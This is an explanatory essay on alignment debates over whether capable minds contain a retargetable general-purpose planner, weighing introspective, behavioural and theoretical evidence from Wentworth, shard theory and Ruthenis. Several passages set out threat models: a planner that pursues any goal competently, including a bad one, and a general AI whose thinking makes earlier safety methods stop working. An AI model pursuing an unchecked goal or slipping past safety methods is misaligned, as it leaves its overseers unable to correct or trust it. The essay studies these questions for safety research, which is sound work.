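# Appeals to Introspection in Alignment Arguments for General-Purpose Search, and Their Critics

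## What is claimed about general-purpose search, and what counts as introspective evidence

General-purpose search is a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether highly capable minds contain such a process. Some think these minds contain a single planner that works on whatever goal it receives, from buying groceries to designing a vaccine. Others think a capable mind is a large collection of learned influences, each active in particular circumstances, whose combined effect only looks like the work of one planner. Daniel Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP, asked whether superhuman AI would resemble a ruthless optimizer with one consistent aim or "a mishmash of contextually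 activated desires".

Both sides argue from human beings, the most familiar example of a generally capable mind. Sometimes they cite what people can do, and sometimes they appeal, openly or not, to what reasoning seems like to the person doing it. The second kind of evidence is introspective. Psychologists stopped relying on introspection as their main method in the 1920s, but it may still have some value here. How much depends on exactly what the person is reporting and on the steps that lead from one person's report to a claim about machines.

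### The terms of the dispute

The definition of general-purpose search comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He limited the term to planning, leaving out other parts of problem-solving such as gathering information and carrying out the plan. A route-finding program is a small-scale example of search. The same code can find a route between any two towns on its map. The program is therefore retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal without any other change. It is not very general, since it can only find routes.

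A heuristic is a learned or derived shortcut. Some heuristics narrow what a planner must consider, as when a driver looks first at roads that head roughly towards the destination. Others determine an action directly, as when a commuter turns left at the usual corner without considering alternatives. Both camps accept that minds use many heuristics. They disagree about whether the heuristics serve a planner or produce the behaviour that people attribute to one. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the second possibility for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It says they may be using "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing that deserves to be called search.

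The goal slot is a supposed separate part of a mind that holds the current goal and that someone could rewrite without altering the planner. This is a stronger idea than retargetability, which requires only that the goal can be changed, whether or not one identifiable part holds it. *Searching for Search* gives a reason to expect the two to go together, because a general-purpose algorithm's target cannot be built into the search and has to be supplied as an input. But an input need not be stored in one place, and the post acknowledges that nobody yet knows what form the target would take inside a search process that a network had learned, or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

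In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile, a reward that strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, applies the word to artificial networks as well as to brains.

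Lastly, a coherent optimizer is an agent whose choices all serve one consistent ranking of outcomes. A mind can contain a general planner without being a coherent optimizer. A smoker may plan ingeniously how to quit, and two days later plan just as ingeniously how to buy cigarettes at midnight. If one planner did both jobs, it was retargetable, but the smoker was still not pursuing a single consistent set of ends. Evidence that a general planner exists therefore does not settle at least two further claims, that its goal can be replaced and that the whole mind serves one ranking.

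### Why the answer matters for alignment

If a powerful AI system had a planner with a goal slot, its developers could in principle re-aim it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, another Alignment Forum post, describes how. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention or human values, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Finding the concept is hard, according to the post, because even if the AI has concepts that correspond to what people care about, they could be very fuzzy, and picking out the right one would take much better tools for reading a network's internals.

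This architecture also makes the first view alarming, because a planner that accepts any goal will pursue a bad one just as competently. *Searching for Search* describes general-purpose search "of the kind that humans possess" as the most concerning kind of internal optimization. The paper thereby assumes that humans have such search, which is part of what the two camps dispute.

A mind made of shards, by contrast, would have no single place where a developer could write the right goal, and it might have no single goal for which it would sacrifice everything else. Alignment work would then concentrate on which influences training strengthens and when they become active, which is roughly the research programme that shard theorists pursue. A developer who guessed wrong about the architecture could spend years looking for a central goal that does not exist, or could tune many small influences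 while a planner somewhere in the system kept pursuing a goal that nobody had checked.

### Four kinds of evidence about human minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a means of learning about one's own current, or very recently past, mental states or processes. It adds that people can also learn about their own minds in the same ways they learn about other people's, such as by reading psychology books, seeing a face in the mirror, or examining readouts of brain activity or patterns in past behaviour. A statement about "how I think" or "how we think" is therefore not necessarily introspective. For example, someone who says "I plan badly when I'm tired" may have learned this from missed appointments recorded in a diary.

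For claims about planning, it helps to keep four kinds of evidence apart.

| Kind of evidence | An example about planning | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| First-person report | "I found a free hour first, and only then thought about which shop" | Only the person reporting, at the time or just after |
| Observed behaviour | One employee finds housing, writes policies and ships books in the same job | Anyone who watches or has the records |
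| Brain data | Recordings made while someone plans a route; changes in planning after an injury | Anyone with the recordings |
| Theoretical argument | Training favours compact machinery, and one reusable planner is more compact than many special ones | Anyone who examines the premises |

Real arguments mix these kinds of evidence, sometimes within a page. The post by johnswentworth opens with the job of a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and get books abroad by Christmas. That is behavioural evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's introspection. The post then presents a shopper's plan for a trip to the grocery store in the first person (my calendar is tight, so I should pick a time early on). This reads like an introspective report, yet the post describes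 the reasoning as going on "mostly at the subconscious level". If so, the shopper did not observe most of those steps, and the passage is at least partly a reconstruction of what must have happened. Later the post argues that training favours compact and reusable machinery, which is a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the shopper example.

"Humans can do many different jobs" is thus a claim about behaviour, even when it appears next to a description of what planning feels like. Showing that introspection is unreliable does not weaken it.

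The behavioural claim shows that something in people copes with a wide range of goals, but not what that something is. One planner and a sufficiently rich stock of learned influences could both get the books shipped by Christmas. The dispute, however, is about internal structure. *Searching for Search* quotes a well-known definition on which a system counts as an optimizer only if it searches internally, guided by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A list of accomplishments cannot establish that a system meets this definition. Introspection is tempting because it seems to reveal the mechanism.

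Other writers on the same side also have mixed grounds. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. Answering the complaint that such views are not based on anything, he appealed to "data regarding human cognition and behavior". He wondered whether it would help to cite research on, among other things, the g-factor (the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others) and situations in which people behave approximately like rational agents. Whether or not those findings support his conclusion, they are not introspective, and a critic who treated his whole case as a report of how his own mind feels would misdescribe it.

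### Reports of content and reports of process

First-person reports come in two kinds. A content report states what someone was thinking, such as "I was wondering whether the shop would still be open." A process report states what mechanism produced the thought or choice, as in "I chose that shop by comparing the distances." The two can sound alike, and people switch between them without noticing.

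The distinction owes its prominence to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments. The paper borrows an illustration from George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they usually say that it just came to them. One acquaintance of the two psychologists insisted that he did know the process, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But he still could not say how his uncle's name had come to him, so he had reported an intermediate result and mistaken it for the mechanism.

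Nisbett and Wilson doubted only some of what people say about themselves. They held that a person knows the focus of her attention and her current sensations, and knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. Sceptics sometimes forget this part of their view. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, a study of how people report their wandering thoughts, points out that people who are often wrong about why they think something need not often be wrong about what they think.

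Plans are on the list, so "I'm going to shop at six, on the way home" is a content report and deserves to be believed. A report that the calendar came to mind first, then the choice of shop, then the frozen food probably deserves to be believed too. But the shopper cannot tell from that sequence why the calendar came first. The contents would be the same whether a general planner had picked out time as the tightest constraint or a busy person had acquired the habit of thinking about the calendar whenever an errand comes up.

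The boundary between content and process may not be entirely fixed. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people fail to report some mental processes only because they are not attending to them, just as viewers absorbed in a task can miss a gorilla walking through the scene. He suggests that people might learn to report these processes with training. He grants that there is very little direct evidence for this so far, and he limits the proposal to the upper levels of a process. For example, people who judge how common homicide is by how easily examples come to mind might learn to notice that they are calling up examples, but he does not expect them to notice the memory algorithm that retrieves them.

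If Morris is right, a practised observer might one day report truthfully, "I set aside every constraint except time." That would be evidence about how the plan came about, but however accurate it was, it would not show that the planner is general-purpose. Introspection, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, covers only what is happening in the mind now or happened a moment ago. Retargetability is a claim about what the same machinery would do with a different goal, which nobody can observe within a single episode of planning. To conclude that their planning is retargetable, a person has to remember other episodes, judge that they felt similar, and infer that one mechanism produced them all. They have no special authority over that last inference just because the mind is their own.

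### The three links of an introspective argument

An argument that starts from what planning is like for one person and ends with a claim about AI has to establish three things.

1. Accuracy: the report describes the process that really produced the plan.
2. Generality across people: other people share that process.
3. Transfer: artificial systems will have it too.

The argument needs all three to be true. Someone who is 80 percent confident of the first, of the second given the first, and of the third given the other two should be about 51 percent confident that all three are true. That is the probability that the argument succeeds. Its conclusion could still be true if one of the three were false, because behaviour, brain data or theory might support it independently.

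Each of the critics' objections targets a particular link. Experiments on mistaken self-explanation bear on accuracy, as do shard theory proponents' alternative account of what produces the experience of planning and the suggestion that the brain's picture of its own workings is simplified. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists use first-person reports as data without taking them at face value, and when a report conflicts with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, they side with the model.

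The alignment literature pays less attention to generality across people, perhaps because writers so readily say "we". Early psychologists argued over whether thoughts can occur without a sensory component, such as an image. Both sides agreed that the question was empirical, and both relied on introspection alone to answer it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the result as a futile standoff of "my introspection against yours". The same thing could easily happen with planning. One person might report starting from a goal and working backwards, while another reports being driven by habits and moods and finding a reason afterwards. Either of them may be misdescribing what happened, or their minds may work differently, and further introspection by either one will not show which.

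Objections about machines target the transfer step, the inference from humans to machines. One such objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, is too unlike human learning to produce the same structure. Shard theorists cannot use this objection freely, because their own account of values covers both brains and artificial networks and so needs a transfer step too. Dropping introspection does not remove the need for this step. Someone who argues only from the variety of jobs that people can do has no first-person report to defend, but must still infer a mechanism from human behaviour and then infer a mechanism in machines from the one in humans.

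## Deriving a search algorithm from how a shopping trip is planned

In August 2022, John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposed aligning an AI by finding the search process inside it and giving that process a better goal. Many who doubted the plan had a cruder kind of search in mind than he did. In another post later that month, he explained what he meant by search, using human planning as his model, and then argued that trained networks are likely to contain it.

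Wentworth's opening example, the colleague with a dozen unrelated jobs, is behavioural evidence. It is stronger than a bare list of accomplishments because the colleague did most of the jobs only once and did them decently, which Wentworth could judge because he was one of the users. Nobody can learn special shortcuts for placating a party's neighbours by doing it once, so whatever the colleague relied on must have come from somewhere else. But it could have come from other jobs. Many of the twelve tasks involve writing to people, guessing what they will object to and meeting a deadline, and someone who had learned those parts separately could recombine them in a new job.

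### A plan made from constraints

The grocery trip is meant to show how such a capability works. The shopper has a tight calendar but a dozen shops in different places to choose from, so they decide on a time before choosing a shop. After looking at the calendar, they pick a shop near where they will be during a free slot. They then realize that frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day. In johnswentworth's terms, time is a taut constraint and location a slack one, and the sensible rule is to settle the taut one first.

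He contrasts this with "babble and prune", in which a planner generates complete candidate plans and throws out the bad ones. A hypothetical shopper with twelve shops, thirty free half-hours in the week and five possible routes has 12 × 30 × 5 = 1,800 complete plans. Choosing a time, then a shop, then a route means looking at 30 + 12 + 5 = 47 options at most. Each further feature of the plan multiplies the number of complete plans but only adds to the number of options the shopper looks at when choosing step by step. The saving shrinks if later choices overturn earlier ones, as partly happens here with the frozen food.

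Leon Lang, commenting on the post, objected that people sometimes do babble. Chess players think of moves and evaluate them, and Lang remembered an interview in which Magnus Carlsen said that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions. Lang added that finding the open shops near a given place seems to need no enumeration only because a computer does the enumerating. Wentworth answered that babbling is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work lies in reducing a big problem to small ones. This concedes that human planning includes some enumeration, so the remaining dispute is about how much, which neither Carlsen's remark nor the shopper's train of thought can settle.

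Another problem is that Wentworth must have inferred the shopper's steps rather than observed them, since he concedes that most of the train of thought is subconscious. He may have worked backwards from the finished plan, but a plan to shop at six on the way home fits several histories. The shopper may have started with the calendar, may have started with the freezer and noticed afterwards that six was free, or may simply shop at six every Tuesday. Or Wentworth may have asked himself how an efficient planner would do it, in which case the passage applies a theory of planning to groceries and can't also be evidence for that theory. The wording suggests something like this, because the steps come with their justifications. The calendar restricts the options a lot, "so I should worry about that early", which is a process report, the kind of report people most often get wrong.

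The claim that people settle the tightest constraint first could be tested by observing their behaviour. A shopper with an empty calendar and only one shop within reach should start with the place. Psychologists' experiments on how people simplify planning problems are a better guide than anyone's reconstruction of an errand. *Searching for Search* notes that master chess players memorize positions from real games much better than novices do, but that the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Masters apparently work with familiar groupings rather than individual pieces, so they do compress the problem, as Wentworth thinks people do. But someone who thinks that minds consist of many learned influences would also expect masters to have a large stock of familiar groupings.

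Wentworth wrote the post to correct the misunderstanding that search must mean listing whole plans. For that, he needed only a procedure that could work, whether or not any shopper has ever followed it. But he also concludes that "humans' general-purpose internal search" mostly has this form, and for that conclusion it matters whether the story accurately describes how people plan.

### How much the definition requires

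Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal, and its output, a plan, without specifying how the process works internally. The process must succeed on a broad range of problems, but not necessarily on all of them. Ivan Vendrov, another alignment researcher, had described search as listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences. Wentworth replied that an observer evaluates consequences to check whether a search process has done its job, but the process itself may do little of this evaluation.

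Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, suggested in a comment that "general-purpose planning" would be a better name, because "search" brings to mind specific algorithms from computer science. He then noticed that "planning" has a similar problem, since it also names a subfield of AI. Wentworth wanted readers to think of the computer science algorithms, because they don't look like babble and prune, and he expected human search to differ from it in many of the same ways.

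Oliver Sourbut thought the definition too broad. Statisticians can fit a line to data with a formula that gives the best answer directly, by inverting a matrix. The formula takes a problem and returns a solution, but Sourbut would call it a powerful heuristic. He reserves "search" for processes that generate proposals and evaluate them. A practised statistician may consider only one proposal, "use the formula", and accept it at once. Sourbut would still count this as deliberation, because she would have rejected the formula if the data had too many dimensions for it.

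Under Wentworth's broad definition, the colleague's versatility at his job nearly establishes general-purpose search by itself, since he takes in goals and produces workable plans. Under Sourbut's definition, someone would also have to find out whether anything inside him weighs proposals. The plan to retarget an AI's search depends on what is inside the AI, so an argument that establishes search only in the broad sense does not justify relying on a distinct inner planner.

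### Problem relaxation and A*

Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. Straight-line distance helps a driver choose roads but doesn't help anyone moderate an online debate. This makes it puzzling how a planner could be both efficient and general. Part of Wentworth's solution is that heuristics can be produced by general methods. The best understood is problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line from start to finish, and the planner can then explore first in directions that shorten the line.

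Relaxing a problem by removing a constraint only adds options, so the best solution to the relaxed problem is always at least as good as the best solution to the real one. An estimate based on it may therefore be too optimistic, but never too pessimistic.

A* (pronounced "A star"), a route-finding algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) presented in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, exploits estimates of this kind. For each place n that the algorithm has reached, it calculates

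f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. The algorithm repeatedly selects the place with the lowest f. If that place is the goal, it stops. Otherwise it expands the place, which means following each road out of it and calculating f for the places at the other end.

A traveller starts at S and wants to reach T. The road from S to A is 4 units long, and the road from S to B is 3. The road from A to T is 5 units long, and the road from B to T is 8. The straight-line distance to T is 4 from A and 7 from B.

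| Place | g, cost from S | h, straight line to T | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 10 |

B is closer to the start, but A has the lower total, so the algorithm expands A first. This gives a route to T with a total of 4 + 5 = 9. Nothing remains to travel at T, so its f is also 9, which is below B's 10, and the algorithm stops and returns 9. It doesn't need to expand B, because any route through B must total at least 10 (the actual total is 11). With no estimates (h = 0 everywhere), the algorithm would have expanded B first, because 3 is less than 4, and found the same answer with one more expansion.

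We can retarget the algorithm by changing the goal from T to B without changing the program. The straight-line distance from B to itself is 0, so B's f is 3 + 0 = 3. A's f must be at least 4, because the route to A already has length 4. The algorithm selects B, finds that it is the goal, and returns 3.

It matters that the values of h changed along with the goal. If the program had been set to stop at B but had kept the old estimates, it would have expanded A (f = 8), then T (f = 9), before reaching B (f = 10). On this small map it would still have returned 3, after two unnecessary expansions, but on a larger map it might have returned a route that was not the shortest. The program is retargetable because it contains a rule for estimating the distance to any goal, not just a list of distances to T.

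Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest path whenever h never overestimates the remaining distance. They also proved that, if the estimates are consistent with one another, no algorithm with the same guarantee and no better information expands fewer nodes, apart from ties. These theorems don't depend on how anyone plans a trip, but they assume that someone has already described the problem as a graph. Lang made the related point that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless the planner already knows how to divide the problem into parts. On a road map, the programmer has done that work. A shopper has to pick time, place and frozen food out of everything that could affect the trip, and relaxation doesn't explain how.

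### The origin of A*

In his reply to Turner, Wentworth said that people come up with algorithms like A* by thinking about how a human would solve the problem better and then writing a program that works more like a human. If he is right, introspection has a good record as a source of search algorithms.

The published history of A* gives this little support. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael presented their algorithm as combining two research traditions. Mathematicians had procedures that always found the shortest path but paid little attention to how long they took, while programmers used special knowledge of a problem to save time and usually lost the guarantee. In their main example, the special knowledge is that no road between two cities can be shorter than the airline distance. They didn't appeal to human thought. Pohl's *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph* (1970) traces the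 work to the need to guide a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot could estimate straight-line distances, and the three researchers found out how to use them. Hart gives a similar account in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017). The robot, Shakey, had to find its way around, so the team developed several shortest-path algorithms, including A*.

Another part of Shakey, its planning program STRIPS, was more plausibly derived from how people think. STRIPS used means-ends analysis, which looks for actions that reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. As Hart recounted, this strategy was familiar from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which the two had also offered as a model of human thinking.

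Researchers working on similar programs did consider how people solve problems. Doran and Michie (1966), in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program*, described a program that, like A*, always expanded the most promising position, though it judged promise only by the estimated distance to the goal. They remarked that human problem-solving is notable for finding effective approaches without enumeration. They also reported how well people did on the eight-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small square board. The shortest possible solutions were 30 to 40 percent as long as those newcomers found, and 70 to 90 percent as long as those of experienced players. Doran and Michie used people's performance as a standard of comparison, but did not build the program from anyone's account of their own thinking.

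One of A*'s inventors could still have looked at a map, noticed his own eye going towards the destination, and built on that. But this would support Wentworth's argument less than it might seem. An algorithm modelled on how planning seems to someone will naturally resemble that impression, so the resemblance confirms nothing about the brain. It would be somewhat better evidence if engineers had arrived at A* from work on robots and geometry alone.

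### Whether heuristics carry over to new goals

The other part of Wentworth's solution is that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the exact goal. Someone short of time can begin with the calendar when planning a meeting, a holiday, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Straight-line distance helps in finding a route between almost any two towns. Wentworth attributes this to constraints shared by problems in the same environment, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limited time and money. The same few constraints tend to be limiting for very different goals. He also expects distant parts of the world to affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, which would therefore be worth influencing whatever the goal.

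A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* countered with the chess program Stockfish, which combines retargetable search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. Its evaluations of winning chances and its table of solved endgames would be useless for maximizing the number of pawns it ever had. The commenter expected the best algorithms for a fixed amount of computation to be specialised in this way, so that general ones could not compete. Another participant agreed that specialised systems would often be faster, but said that they would not be general intelligences and that general systems pose most of the danger.

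Early research on heuristic search supports the commenter's worry. Pohl observed that the most efficient estimates draw on the particular domain, and that knowing when to attack a chess king with a pawn storm is of no obvious use in planning a travelling salesman's route. He also calculated how much extra search inaccurate estimates can cause. On an endlessly branching binary tree, if the goal is k steps away and the estimates can be wrong by up to e steps, an algorithm that weights g and h equally expands 2^e × k + 1 nodes in the worst case. For a goal ten steps away, perfect estimates mean 11 expansions, and estimates that can be off by five mean as many as 321. A general planner that makes its own heuristics doesn't need them to be perfect, but it may have to search much more than a specialist if its heuristics are even slightly worse.

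Wentworth's claim is most defensible for maps, where distance to the goal means the same thing for every goal. The calendar example is weaker evidence than it looks, since it depends on the same unobserved sequence of thoughts as the rest of the shopping story. Stockfish shows that a new goal can make most of a system's heuristics useless even when the environment, a chessboard with fixed rules, stays the same.

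### Reasons to expect search in trained networks

Two arguments support the step from human planning to machines, and neither involves shopping. The first is that even a system with only one final goal has a use for a retargetable planner, one that accepts many goals, because such a planner can call itself on subproblems. For example, to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint.

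Vendrov objected that the benefit depends on a network running the same machinery repeatedly, which transformers cannot do within a single pass. *Searching for Search* explains that information in a transformer flows through a fixed number of layers that do not share weights, so a subroutine needed in several layers has to be learned separately in each. This limit applies to producing one word or word fragment. Current models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back in, which lets them reuse the same weights as many times as needed.

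The second argument is about compression. In johnswentworth's version, a policy that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy works only if certain parameters each fall within the right tenth of their range. If it depends on five parameters, one in 100,000 of the possible settings will work. If it depends on eight, only one in 100 million will, so a random setting is a thousand times more likely to produce the first policy. A network that faces varied problems also needs to be general. According to the argument, the most compact way to be general is to have a few reusable pieces, such as a planner and a means of generating heuristics, instead of many specialized ones.

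Thane Ruthenis suggested adding that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, this selects for generality directly as well as through compactness. Wentworth welcomed the addition.

Vendrov thought the compression argument was wrong for the machine learning of the time. On what he took to be the standard explanation, training with a penalty on large weights favours policies whose weights are small in total, not necessarily policies with short descriptions. He also asked why, if most parameters were free to vary, nobody could shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He said researchers managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half of its directions free would already be a very large target, and that free directions need not line up with individual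 parameters that someone could delete. He had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov's evidence is also dated, because models far smaller than GPT-3 now outperform it, although developers trained them on more data rather than simply shrinking GPT-3.

Even if training favours compactness, it also favours speed, and search is often compact but slow. A short program that works out good chess openings by looking ahead can replace a book of memorized ones, but consulting the book is faster. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on the task and on how much computation the network has for each decision. Vendrov finished the post expecting A*-like algorithms substantially more than before. He was persuaded by problem relaxation, which offers a general way to reduce the computation search needs.

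### What retargeting needs inside a network

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* explicitly assumes that the AI will develop a retargetable search process and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Wentworth thought researchers would probably have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before the system became dangerous. He didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because even a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He added that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

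Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about will contain such a search. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak arguments in its favour. If a model comes up with ten plans and picks the best, most of the intelligence lies in whatever came up with those ten, and changing how it picks may achieve little. His exchange with Wentworth below *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* brought out several conditions that the two original assumptions leave implicit. Altogether the proposal needs the following to be true:

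1. The network represents the intended target in a form that researchers can find, or can build from its other concepts.
2. It contains a planner that receives its goal as an input, and researchers can tell this planner apart from the rest of the network.
3. Researchers can distinguish the final goal from the subgoals that the planner gives itself.
4. The planner's heuristics work for the new goal, or the planner can generate new ones that do.
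5. The planner controls what the system does.

The third condition follows from the argument about subproblems. A planner on its way to Seattle has Sacramento as its goal at some point, and overwriting the goal then would change one stage of the journey but not the destination. Wentworth said he wanted to retarget only the "outermost call", the search that all the others serve. The fourth condition concerns the problem of the outdated distances to T. Shah raised this problem, saying that retargeting A* requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and Wentworth answered with problem relaxation. By the end, Shah accepted that a trained program could have the architecture Wentworth described, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

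The fifth condition comes from Wentworth's remarks about people. Shah asked whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could easily retarget that person's search, and expected the answer to be no. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", and cited the colleague's dozen jobs as proof that people contain a retargetable search and that others retarget it all the time. But he added that most people "mostly just operate out of cache", relying on stored answers, and that a person with one hardwired target would be quite different from a normal human. If so, most ordinary behaviour bypasses the planner, and that could easily include the weekly shopping.

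The dozen jobs also support a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. When an employer asks the colleague to ship books by Christmas, the colleague presumably does it because he wants to do his job well, or to keep it. The request changes what he is working on but not why he works, so it is evidence that people can take on new subgoals. Retargeting the outermost call would mean replacing whatever made him willing to take the request, and none of the dozen jobs is an example of that.

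### The argument without the shopping trip

Each premise in the post has its own kind of support, so deleting the shopping story affects some of them and leaves others alone.

| Premise | Kind of support | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| One person can do many unfamiliar jobs | Behavioural | Unchanged |
| People plan by settling the tightest constraint first | Introspective in form, mostly reconstruction | Loses its main support |
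| Search can find the best plan without listing whole plans | Mathematical | Unchanged, with A* as an example |
| Relaxation produces heuristics for many different goals | Mathematical, once someone has identified the constraints | Unchanged |
| Heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal | Mathematical for maps, introspective for the calendar | Holds for maps, open elsewhere |
| Subproblems make a retargetable planner useful | Mathematical | Unchanged, where a network can reuse its machinery |
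| Training favours compact, general machinery | Mathematical, with a disputed assumption about training | Unchanged and still disputed |

Most of the case for expecting search in machines therefore still holds, except for the link between the colleague's versatility and a planner of this particular design.

This weakens the forecast about networks, because Wentworth needs to show that an undirected process such as evolution or training can produce retargetable search, and the human mind is the only example in his post. A* proves that such search can exist, but three people designed it. If nobody knows how people plan, the forecast has to rest on the arguments about subproblems and compression, or on finding retargetable search inside a trained network.

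## The argument that human understanding reveals an all-or-nothing general intelligence

Thane Ruthenis's case for general intelligence starts from the range of things people can understand, not from how they plan everyday tasks such as a trip to the shops. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), he argued that a human mind can in principle model anything, that general intelligence is a planner able to use any such model, and that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

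He traces most of his disagreement with more optimistic researchers to the claim that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. If he is right, an AI that acquires it will think in ways that no earlier AI did, and safety methods that developers tested on earlier systems will stop working just as failures become more dangerous. If general intelligence comes in degrees, developers can correct their mistakes on weaker systems as they go.

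### From universal computers to universal minds

Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, an idea from computer science. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A device that checks whether every opening bracket in a formula has a closing one might only be able to remember whether it is zero, one, two or three brackets deep. It would fail on a formula nested four deep, and giving it one more state would only raise the limit by one. A device that can write on an unlimited strip of paper and read it back has no such limit. With suitable rules, it can also sort names, play chess or simulate any other computer. There are several grades of weaker device, but any given device is either Turing-complete or not.

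His other comparison is with probability theory. A few simple requirements on consistent reasoning determine its rules, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow them. Ruthenis takes the two examples to show that an important ability can be all-or-nothing and that there may be only one way to have it. He then argues as follows:

1. People can form a model of any mathematical object.
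2. Mathematics can describe everything in the world.
3. People can therefore understand any system and solve problems in any environment.
4. An agent in a world larger than its own mind needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to reason about.
5. Any generally capable agent will therefore be general in the way that people are.

In Ruthenis's account, people understand complicated systems by grouping their parts. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. The group follows different rules from its members, and people learn those rules too. Some systems may still be too complicated to hold in mind, but Ruthenis regards this as only a limit on how much people can hold at once, which pen and paper can relieve. For example, hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, because the school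 method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, but people can use the same method on paper.

However, the ability to compute anything with pen and paper is not enough for his argument, because people can carry out a computation without understanding it. A patient clerk with pen and paper is a universal computer, but could work through every arithmetical step of a weather forecasting program without learning anything about the weather. One commenter similarly argued that human Turing-completeness is not in itself an argument for general intelligence. The commenter added that the conscious, flexible part of the mind can reliably follow only a few tens of steps, while the automatic part is far more powerful but much less flexible.

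Ruthenis accepts that computing is not enough. In the comments, he divided his theory into a way to construct arbitrary models and a planner that can use any of them. The planner is close to what johnswentworth calls general-purpose search. It must be given an objective each time it runs, and it can pursue any objective, so Ruthenis doesn't infer from generality alone that a mind has one fixed goal. However, he has separately defended the idea of wrapper-minds, in which every capacity serves a single top-level goal.

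Ruthenis says that the planner's binariness is "inherited from the binariness of Turing-completeness". But a graded ability can have an all-or-nothing prerequisite. For example, people must be alive to play the piano, but they play it with different degrees of skill. Ruthenis therefore needs a separate reason to think that planners can't be partly general. The reason he offers is a contrast between a planner that needs practice with each new concept and one that can use a new concept as soon as it has a description. Students seem to fall in between. A student might use the idea of a pulley within minutes of hearing about it but need a year to learn to use the more abstract methods of mechanics. Ruthenis could attribute the slower learning to limited memory and skill, but then we couldn't tell from the student's performance whether they are a general planner with poor resources or only a partly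 general one.

To show the planner at work, Ruthenis asks readers to imagine that they have forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe. Someone tells them the rules and gives them an hour to think before they play against a machine that moves at random. He expects them to win easily, by first seeing from the rules that the centre is a good square and only then playing out games in their heads. The centre is good because four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three for a corner and two for the middle of a side. But a player might favour it after counting lines, after imagining a few games too quickly to notice, or out of a habit from other board games, which they would not have forgotten. The player could win in any of these cases, so a win would not show which process they had used. Ruthenis's account of that process is a process report about an experiment that nobody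 has run.

### How Ruthenis knows that people are general

A commenter asked Ruthenis how he knew that humans are generally intelligent, and whether he was extrapolating to other people from introspection about his own thinking. Ruthenis answered "More or less". He added the theoretical argument that human understanding appears to be Turing-complete, and the lack of counterexamples, since people have yet to observe anything they can't model. The commenter was surprised, and would have cited the fact that humans came to do science, considering introspection and theory minor evidence by comparison. Ruthenis replied that he had meant to include science under the lack of counterexamples.

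Introspection cannot reveal this ability, just as it cannot reveal retargetability. Ruthenis can notice himself grasping a new idea, but not an ability to grasp every idea. He may feel that no idea is beyond him in principle, but someone who could not form certain concepts would probably feel the same, because they would not know what they were missing.

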